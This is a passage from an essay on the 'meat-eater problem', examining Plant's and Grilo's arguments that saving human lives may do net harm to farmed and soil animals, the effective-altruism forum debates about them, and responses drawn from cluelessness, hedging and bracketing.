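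Plant finds offsetting hard to justify on either kind of moral theory. For a consequentialist, the rescue and the donation are separate acts, so if the rescue does net harm and the donation does good, the best option is to donate and leave the child in the pond. A donor could answer that he will give to the animal charity only if he saves the child. Plant calls this reply flimsy, because such a donor could surely find another way to motivate himself.

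Non-consequentialists generally think that we may not harm one group and make up for it by helping another. Plant cites an unpublished paper by John, Askell and Wilkinson, who point out that nobody may torture a few people and then pay Amnesty International to prevent an equal amount of torture. Planting trees to absorb the carbon from a flight is different, since the trees may prevent the flight's emissions from harming anyone. Donating to an animal charity is more like the torture case, because it helps different chickens from the ones the saved child will eat.

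But the torture example is a poor match for a rescue. A torturer harms his victims himself, while the passer-by saves a child and allows a harm that the child may later cause. Plant relies on this distinction elsewhere, when he describes the passer-by as choosing between two evils and merely allowing either one. A non-consequentialist could forbid people to offset their own cruelty and still think well of someone who saves a child and then donates to help animals, but would find it harder to explain why the donation is compulsory. Plant thinks it would be a very strange revision of morality if pulling a child from a pond were wrong unless the rescuer also donated.

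### "Let meat eaters drown"

The College Fix, an American news site that covers universities, brought Plant's paper to a wider audience with an article headlined *Let meat eaters drown, Oxford philosopher argues*. The headline presents his conditional argument as advice. The article quotes his main reasoning but leaves out his statement that he cannot show the thesis to be true. The site wrote to him twice for clarification and reported that he had not responded.

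Two philosophers gave the site their objections. Patrick Lee, of Franciscan University of Steubenville, called it "outlandish" to think we can know that a meat eater will cause more evil than good. He added that morality begins with care for persons and their flourishing, and that refusing an easy rescue violates this principle. Plant can reply to the first point that people who are uncertain still have to act on their best estimate. The second is harder for him to answer, since Lee denies that the duty to rescue depends on the total good a rescue does.

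Peter Kreeft, of Boston College, said that human and animal suffering are incomparable because humans are immortal souls. He evidently means that people come first, which is a ranking, so Plant's argument that we may choose either of two incomparable options does not apply to his view. Readers who do not share his belief about souls would need another reason for putting people first.

### The billion-dollar post

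A larger dispute began on 22 December 2024, when Grilo published *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*. The EA Forum lists 108 comments on it. The title refers to the $1.09 billion that GiveWell had granted to programmes affecting people in the countries he studied. He also named eight organisations that Ambitious Impact had helped found in India and Nigeria. He wrote that he was not confident the grants were harmful overall, and much of his complaint was about openness. He noted that GiveWell's models have hundreds of rows, with adjustments as small as 1 per cent, but nothing for farmed animals.

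A GiveWell employee, who stressed that this was a personal view, declined to argue about prices or diets because those were not the real reasons for disagreeing. The employee gave animals much less weight than Grilo did, and would reject any weight that made saving children's lives bad on balance. The employee admitted having no tight philosophical defence for this commitment, but said it was firmer than any such defence would be. The employee was Indian and would never believe the world would be better if the children nearby were dead.

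Another commenter respected the honesty but called this textbook motivated reasoning, because it starts with the conclusion and works back to the premises. A third defended the method, arguing that effective altruists are more likely to go wrong by following convincing but mistaken arguments than by holding on to their starting beliefs.

Rejecting a premise because of what it implies is a normal way to argue in ethics. Plant does it when he rejects steep discounts for animals because of what they imply about disabled people, although he writes that finding his own conclusion distasteful is no reason to reject it. The problem with the employee's position is that it makes the weight of a chicken's suffering depend on how many chickens people eat. If everyone ate twice as many, the highest weight the employee could accept would fall by half, although nothing about chickens had changed. Someone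 equally certain that children should be saved could avoid this by rejecting premise 5, which would give the chickens' suffering its full weight and still leave the child with a claim to rescue.

Several commenters found the argument repugnant. One said the same logic could justify school shootings. Grilo answered that killing people would be a bad way to help animals, partly because a murderer would lose the chance to donate. Pressed on whether he would kill people if nobody could find out, he said no, because the guilt would make him less productive and reduce his donations. He also said he would choose an option that involved killing if it were certain to produce more welfare, though he saw nothing close to that in the real world. These answers follow from his utilitarianism and will not reassure readers who think murder wrongs the victim.

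Another commenter showed that the argument does not depend on Grilo's moral theory. Someone can think that a person's continued life does net harm and also that killing her would be wrong. The problem arises for anyone who gives to global health charities, thinks animal suffering can sometimes outweigh large benefits to people, and thinks we should not make harmful donations. Common-sense morality lets people keep their money for their own children or give it to cancer research, so it also lets them decline to fund bed nets.

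This defence is sound within its scope, but it is hard to limit to charity. A critic replied that the same reasoning would apply to rescuing drowning strangers and to voting. A voter who accepted it would have a reason to oppose safety standards for toasters, or the American law that makes hospitals treat emergency patients who cannot pay. Grilo responded that voting takes too much time to be worthwhile for someone who cares about animals, which does not explain how such a person should vote. The defender conceded that the critic was probably right.

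Others thought the argument unjust to the poor. One wrote that rich countries cause most animal suffering, yet the proposal is to stop saving the world's most disadvantaged people. Another asked readers to imagine doctors going on strike in their own country so that more meat eaters would die. Grilo's estimates support this complaint, since his ratio for Nigeria is less than a sixth of his ratio for the world. Anyone who applied the argument consistently would question hospitals in rich countries before bed nets in poor ones. This unfairness is a strong reason to reject the "should not" form of premise 5, though it does not change the total of harm and benefit.

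Some participants thought the debate focused on the wrong harm. In August 2024, Ben Millwood argued in a reply to sammyboiz that a donation to global health harms animals mainly because the money does not go to an animal charity.

Some commenters also worried about how the discussion would look to outsiders. One downvoted Grilo's post, thinking that a reporter who found it would write badly of both effective altruism and animal welfare, and that it might put off people who were considering a pledge to give. Another objected to the provocative title, and Grilo defended it by pointing to the word "may" and the question mark. The College Fix's headline suggests that the worry about reporters was reasonable.

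Some of the argument was about the name. Commenters asked Grilo to write "meat eating problem" so that the blame would fall on the practice rather than the people, and he agreed. An older version of the EA Forum's topic page is titled *Meat-eater problem*, but the version last edited on 23 December, the day after Grilo's post, is titled "Meat-eating problem" and gives the older names in brackets.

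### What the charities say

*Should GiveWell offer Animal Welfare regrants on an opt-in basis?*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes GiveWell's reasons for not recommending animal charities. GiveWell says that its research capacity is limited and that two organisations it knows well, Open Philanthropy and Animal Charity Evaluators, already study the question. These reasons do not explain why its estimates for human charities leave out harm to animals. One commenter suspected that GiveWell was being polite, since any weight it chose for animals would cause a huge controversy. An early post on GiveWell's blog dismissed giving to animal charities as doing almost no good.

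By contrast, Ambitious Impact's chief executive, Joey Savoie, says that the organisation considers effects on farmed and wild animals for every programme it examines. Grilo quoted this statement and asked for the reasoning behind it, because he could not see how it was consistent with founding charities that may greatly harm animals.

In late 2025 the argument turned to aid that uses animals directly. Adam, a vegan who had long given to GiveWell, posted *PSA for vegan donors* after a GiveWell podcast mentioned giving poor families livestock as a source of income. When he objected, GiveWell told him that its moral weights did not include animals, so it would not rule out such a programme if it was cost-effective enough. Adam asked GiveWell to avoid these programmes until it had publicly considered how to count animals. He did not object to malaria charities, because he argued that their effect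 on animals is indirect and uncertain, while livestock programmes deliberately involve confinement and slaughter.

This is close to Kamm's distinction, and it has an awkward result, since a few goats in a village might suffer far less than the chickens a rescued child eats over a lifetime. A commenter in Uganda thought animals in village homes often have good lives, and others replied that GiveWell was not funding any livestock programmes and probably never would. Grilo had pressed GiveWell a year earlier to count farmed animals, but now thought it should consider only humans. He expected counting animals to drive away some of its funders, and he had come to believe that effects on tiny soil animals are much larger than effects on farmed animals.

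## Effects left out of the count, and how to choose between charities

Premise 6 is that nothing outside the first four premises reverses the balance between human benefit and farm suffering. Grilo tested this by continuing to add animals to his estimates after December 2024. Within a year, he had changed his verdict on the same charities twice.

### One donation, counted four ways

Grilo estimates that a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities buys 0.0123 years of healthy life, or about four and a half days, if only effects on people are counted. The table shows how the estimate changes as the count expands beyond people.

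| Scope of the count | Grilo's verdict | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| People | Good | GiveWell's cost per life saved |
| Farmed animals added (December 2024) | Harmful in the near term in many countries | Farmed animals have net-negative lives and fairly high welfare ranges |
| Soil animals added (mid-2025) | Very good | Farmland holds fewer soil animals, and their lives are net-negative |
| Soil animals reconsidered (November 2025) | Unknown | Farmland may hold more nematodes or fewer, and their lives may be good or bad |

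People need farmland, and farmland replaces wild habitat. Shulman raised this point about wild animals in 2013, and Grilo extended it to soil animals. Most of these are nematodes, tiny roundworms with a few hundred nerve cells each. There are about 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them, more than 50 billion for every person.

His August 2025 estimate for GiveWell's charities works as follows:

1. A dollar adds 0.0157 years of human life. This is a life expectancy of 64.9 years in low-income countries, divided by a cost of $4,130 per life saved.
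2. Those countries have about 8,700 square metres of farmland per person, so the dollar adds 137 square metres of farmland for a year.
3. Each square metre of farmland holds about 3.9 million fewer soil animals than the habitat it replaces. The dollar therefore prevents 539 million years of soil-animal life.
4. Grilo assumes that an average year for a soil animal is bad, by a quarter as much as its happiest possible year would be good. He takes its welfare range from the square root of its relative neuron count, as he does for chickens. A year of nematode life then does as much harm as losing 0.000013 years of healthy human life.
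5. Preventing all those years is worth 7,500 healthy life years per dollar, and nematodes account for 93 per cent of this.

The soil effect is therefore 610,000 times the benefit to people. Even the 2024 harm ratios for farmed animals are negligible by comparison, as is the harm to mosquitoes from bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Grilo estimates at 763 times the benefit to people.

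If welfare range is proportional to neuron count, the soil effect is only 41.5 times the human benefit. If it is proportional to neuron count raised to the power of about 0.19, which best fits Rethink Priorities' estimates, the soil effect is 263 million times the human benefit. The soil effect dominates in all three cases, so its direction matters more than its size.

Whether the effect is good or bad depends on step 4. Grilo wrote that he could easily imagine nematodes having good lives, in which case saving human lives would be harmful. Under the square-root rule, if an average soil animal's year were better than neutral by just one part in 2.4 million of the value of its happiest possible year, that would be enough to cancel the whole benefit to people.

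Nobody has good evidence about whether the lives of nematodes, mites and springtails are good or bad. For an earlier version of the model, Grilo asked Google's Gemini AI how good these lives are, and it gave three negative numbers. A commenter asked ChatGPT the same question and got three positive numbers. Grilo replied that he put little trust in anyone's guesses, and that most people who work on wild animal welfare would probably guess that these lives are bad.

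Step 3 was also weak. Grilo had no nematode counts for each habitat, so he multiplied counts of soil arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) by 48.9, his estimate of the worldwide ratio of nematodes to arthropods. His model had fewer nematodes on farmland only because farmland has fewer arthropods.

Direct evidence on nematodes conflicts. *Management effects on soil nematode abundance differ among functional groups* (2022) used 6,825 soil samples from around the world and found that nematode numbers generally rose or stayed the same where people managed the land. One of Grilo's readers pointed out that about half the variation in this analysis came from differences between the groups that supplied the data, while land use and environment explained about 17 per cent. The analysis also compared managed with unmanaged land, which is not quite the same as comparing a field with the forest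 it replaced. *Agricultural intensification and urbanization negatively impact soil nematode richness and abundance* (2019), a meta-analysis that compared farmland with forest and natural grassland, found the decline its title describes, although Grilo thought its results for forests were unclear.

In November 2025 Grilo concluded that he did not know whether farmland raises or lowers the number of soil animals. Whether a donation that adds farmland helps or harms them depends on this and on whether their lives are good or bad. He no longer thought it made sense to recommend global health charities for their effects on soil animals.

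### Objections to such calculations

Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which measures how long animals spend in pain, sees little biological reason to think that ants or nematodes can suffer intensely. He also rejects adding mild and severe pain together, because nobody knows how many hours of annoying pain equal one hour of excruciating pain. Grilo is willing to add them, and values preventing one year of suffering at full intensity and a billion years at a billionth of that intensity equally.

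Many people will agree with Alonso, but his view has drawbacks too. Grilo pointed out that, by the institute's own figures, hens in furnished cages suffer slightly less pain at the excruciating level than hens in cage-free aviaries. Someone who cared only about the worst pain would therefore have little reason to support cage-free campaigns.

The commenter who consulted ChatGPT objected to the whole method, arguing that if each new guess about worms can reverse the answer, we will swing between wanting to destroy nature and wanting to destroy humanity. Grilo replied that neither is a real option and that the decisions involve only small changes. That makes the conclusions less alarming, but a donor still has to choose which small change to fund.

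It is also hard to decide what to include in the count. Another writer on the EA Forum noted that the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If there is a one in ten billion chance that atoms are conscious, and each would then have a ten-billionth of a person's welfare range, the atoms matter as much as 10³⁰ people. Nematodes would then be negligible compared with atoms, just as chickens are compared with nematodes.

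### Effects over decades and centuries

The saved child may have children, who will also eat, farm and vote. More people may also speed up innovation, including the development of cheaper meat substitutes. One EA Forum commenter suggested that an extra person could help such substitutes replace farmed animals sooner. Michael St. Jules, who writes there about decisions under uncertainty, replied that one person's contribution seems very small.

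One person's effect on when animal farming ends is small, but even a small effect could matter. On Grilo's 2024 figures, this farming causes the equivalent of about 110 billion lost years of healthy human life each year, or 3,500 every second. A Nigerian child who lives another 60 years causes net harm equivalent to about 72 such years. If her life brought the end of this farming forward by a fiftieth of a second, that would cancel the harm, while an equal delay would double it.

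A person whose life is saved could plausibly reduce animal suffering or add to it. She might become a scientist or a campaigner, or help elect a government that regulates farms. She might instead add to the demand that makes industrial farming profitable in her country, and to the number of people whose jobs depend on it. Karnofsky's argument that progress tends to lead to more progress supports the hopeful view, but progress has also industrialised farming in many countries.

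### Cluelessness

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple from complex cases of cluelessness about an action's total consequences.

Her simple case is helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive, and those children's lives will matter far more than the help did. But for any story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so we should think the two equally likely. The unforeseen effects will almost certainly not actually cancel out, but they add nothing to the expected value of helping, so we can ignore them when we decide.

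In a complex case, we have some reason to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, and other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Saving children changes the size of the population, and the effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical.

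Farmed and soil animals make this case even more complex. Saving a child adds someone who needs food and land, so we cannot match each story about donating with an equally plausible one about not donating. The reasons on each side also come from unrelated fields, such as soil sampling, the study of animal pain and guesses about future politics. By contrast, a donor can ignore the child's influence on which children her neighbours conceive, because that is a simple case.

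One response is to act on a best guess, as Grilo did in mid-2025 when he put the chance that nematodes have bad lives at 58.7 per cent. St. Jules thought a range such as 40 to 70 per cent would be more honest. The expected value of a donation is then positive at one end of the range and negative at the other. Of the rules Greaves explores for this situation, the one she finds most promising implies that there may be no fact about whether the action is permissible.

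She is unsure how serious the problem is, since choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage without feeling paralysed. The comparison with careers is only partly reassuring, because people see how their own and others' careers turn out, but no donor will ever find out whether a bed net was good for nematodes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is worse than she believes.

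### Unawareness

In a 2025 series of posts, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that what he calls unawareness is a deeper problem than uncertainty. Many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we understand others only vaguely. For example, hardly anyone who discussed the meat-eater problem before 2025 had thought of nematodes, so most of them could not have assigned a probability to effects on nematodes.

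DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises. First, to prefer one action for its total consequences, we need grounds to think that an ideally informed version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value. Second, we have no such grounds if our picture of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our picture is always too coarse when the consequences include everything that happens to everyone. He concludes that concern for total welfare never justifies preferring one action to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us, so a donor could accept the argument and still save the child.

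Grilo disputed this in the comments on the 2025 series. He gave donating to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps farms stun shrimp before slaughter, as an example of something clearly good in expectation. Six months later, a reader suggested that his best guess about shrimp welfare had since changed sign twice because of soil animals. Grilo answered that he had only recently studied the question and had no firm best guess. He still thought donating to the project was better than some alternatives, such as killing his family, but he admitted that he had been "a bit overconfident" and did not know whether stunning shrimp raises or lowers total welfare.

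The exchange supports DiGiovanni's claim that new considerations often reverse our conclusions about total welfare, at least for someone who counts as many kinds of effects as Grilo does, but it does not show that every comparison is hopeless. One critic objects that the argument gives no clear way to tell when a picture is detailed enough to trust. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 essay, proposes starting from the reasons for and against particular actions instead of from global expected welfare. That works for someone who sees a child drowning in a pond, but it is less help to a donor choosing between bed nets and hen welfare, who has good reasons to support both.

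### Ranking causes

Millwood compares bed nets with animal charities, which shifts the question from whether the nets do harm to which charity does the most good. Counting only the intended beneficiaries, Grilo estimated in August 2025 that cage-free campaigns produce 0.701 healthy life years per dollar and GiveWell's charities 0.0123, a ratio of 57 to 1.

This ranking holds even under assumptions that would refute premise 4. If welfare range is proportional to neuron count, for example, the campaigns are still almost three times as good as bed nets. A donor could therefore be sure that bed nets do no net harm and still prefer to fund the campaigns.

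But the August model reverses the ranking when it includes soil animals, with 7,500 healthy life years per dollar for GiveWell's charities and 804 for cage-free campaigns. Millwood's comparison also treats failing to help as a kind of harm. He does not think the difference between failing to help and harming matters morally, but a ranking of charities does not show whether donating is worse than doing nothing, which is what sammyboiz had asked.

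### Mixed portfolios

A donor can also spread money across causes. In the comments on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, the GiveWell employee defended Ambitious Impact by arguing that its work for people does a great deal of good if animals matter little, and its work for animals does if they matter a lot, so an organisation that wants to avoid the worst outcomes should fund both. Grilo replied that doing good overall does not justify founding particular organisations that may do great harm.

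St. Jules has argued for this kind of hedging since 2020. He divides his concern among groups such as humans; mammals and birds; fish; and shrimp and insects, partly according to how likely each group is to matter. Someone else could defend very different shares, so much of the disagreement under a portfolio approach becomes disagreement about how large each share should be.

The usual mixture also fails to hedge against effects on soil animals. Grilo estimates that cage-free campaigns also increase farmland, with each dollar adding about 16 square metres for a year, because hens that move around more eat more. If farmland is bad for soil animals, both halves of the mixture harm them.

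A better hedge would include something that reduces farmland. Grilo estimates that each dollar given to School Plates, a British programme for more plant-based school meals, reduces farmland by 610 square metres for a year. About 22 cents given to School Plates would therefore cancel the extra farmland from a dollar given to GiveWell's charities. This offset is rough, because the land may be on different continents and hold different animals.

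### Help that adds few years of life

The mental health programmes that Grilo recommended in 2024 would avoid most of the extra farmland and extra eating. Family planning goes further by reducing the number of people. One EA Forum writer calculated that MSI Reproductive Choices, which provides contraception and abortions, spends about $25 for each unintended pregnancy it prevents. The average Zambian eats roughly 2.6 chickens and 26 fish a year and lives for 62 years, so preventing one birth would spare about 1,770 animals, or 70 per dollar. The writer's figure for the Humane League, an animal charity, was 4 animals per dollar.

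The writer rightly called this analysis very bad. Many couples who avoid a pregnancy have a child later instead, and some of the fish would be wild. The calculation also gives no value to the life of the person who is never born. Anyone who counts that life as a loss has to weigh it against the animal suffering prevented, which is the original harm ratio in reverse. Women's health and freedom are strong justifications for family planning, regardless of what their children would have eaten. Fewer people also means less farmland, so the effect on soil animals remains uncertain.

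### Research

Another commenter found it implausible that anyone should fund whichever programme has the highest average estimate when the estimate depends so heavily on unknowns. The commenter thought it would be better to pay for research, or to save the money until someone has done it. Grilo agreed, and said he had already asked three research groups about projects on soil animals and offered $3,000 of his own, but only one had replied. He later recommended donations to Rethink Priorities restricted to this work.

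Research could probably establish how many nematodes live in a field and in a forest. It would be much harder to establish whether their lives are good, because that depends on whether they feel anything and on how to weigh good moments against bad ones. To be useful, the research would also have to change what donors do, and many would ignore nematodes whatever it found. DiGiovanni doubts that research and saving money are exempt from his argument, since they too have consequences that nobody has thought of.

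### Setting some effects aside

The remaining option is to ignore effects whose value we cannot estimate and base the decision on the rest. DiGiovanni calls this bracketing, and suggests that people who accept it should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits.

Grilo objects that if uncertainty is enough to exclude soil animals, it may exclude farmed ones too. Rethink Priorities' low estimate of the welfare range is zero for salmon, carp and shrimp. Its estimates for chickens run from 0.002 to 0.869. A donor who ignored every effect of very uncertain size would ignore most of the meat-eater problem.

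A narrower rule would exclude only effects whose direction is unknown. Caged hens would still be counted, because few people think their lives are good, even though we do not know how much they suffer. Farmed shrimp would also be counted, since suffocation is bad for them if they feel anything. Nematodes would be excluded, because we do not know whether their lives are good or whether farmland reduces their numbers. Many village chickens would be excluded too, which would weaken the case against saving lives in poor countries more than in rich ones.

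This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it depends on judging each group of animals separately. If a donor asks instead how saving a child affects animals as a whole, it is unknown whether the overall effect is good or bad, so the donor would leave the caged hens out of the count along with the worms. To keep counting the hens, the donor has to hold that a likely harm to them counts against an action even when its effect on all animals together is unknown.
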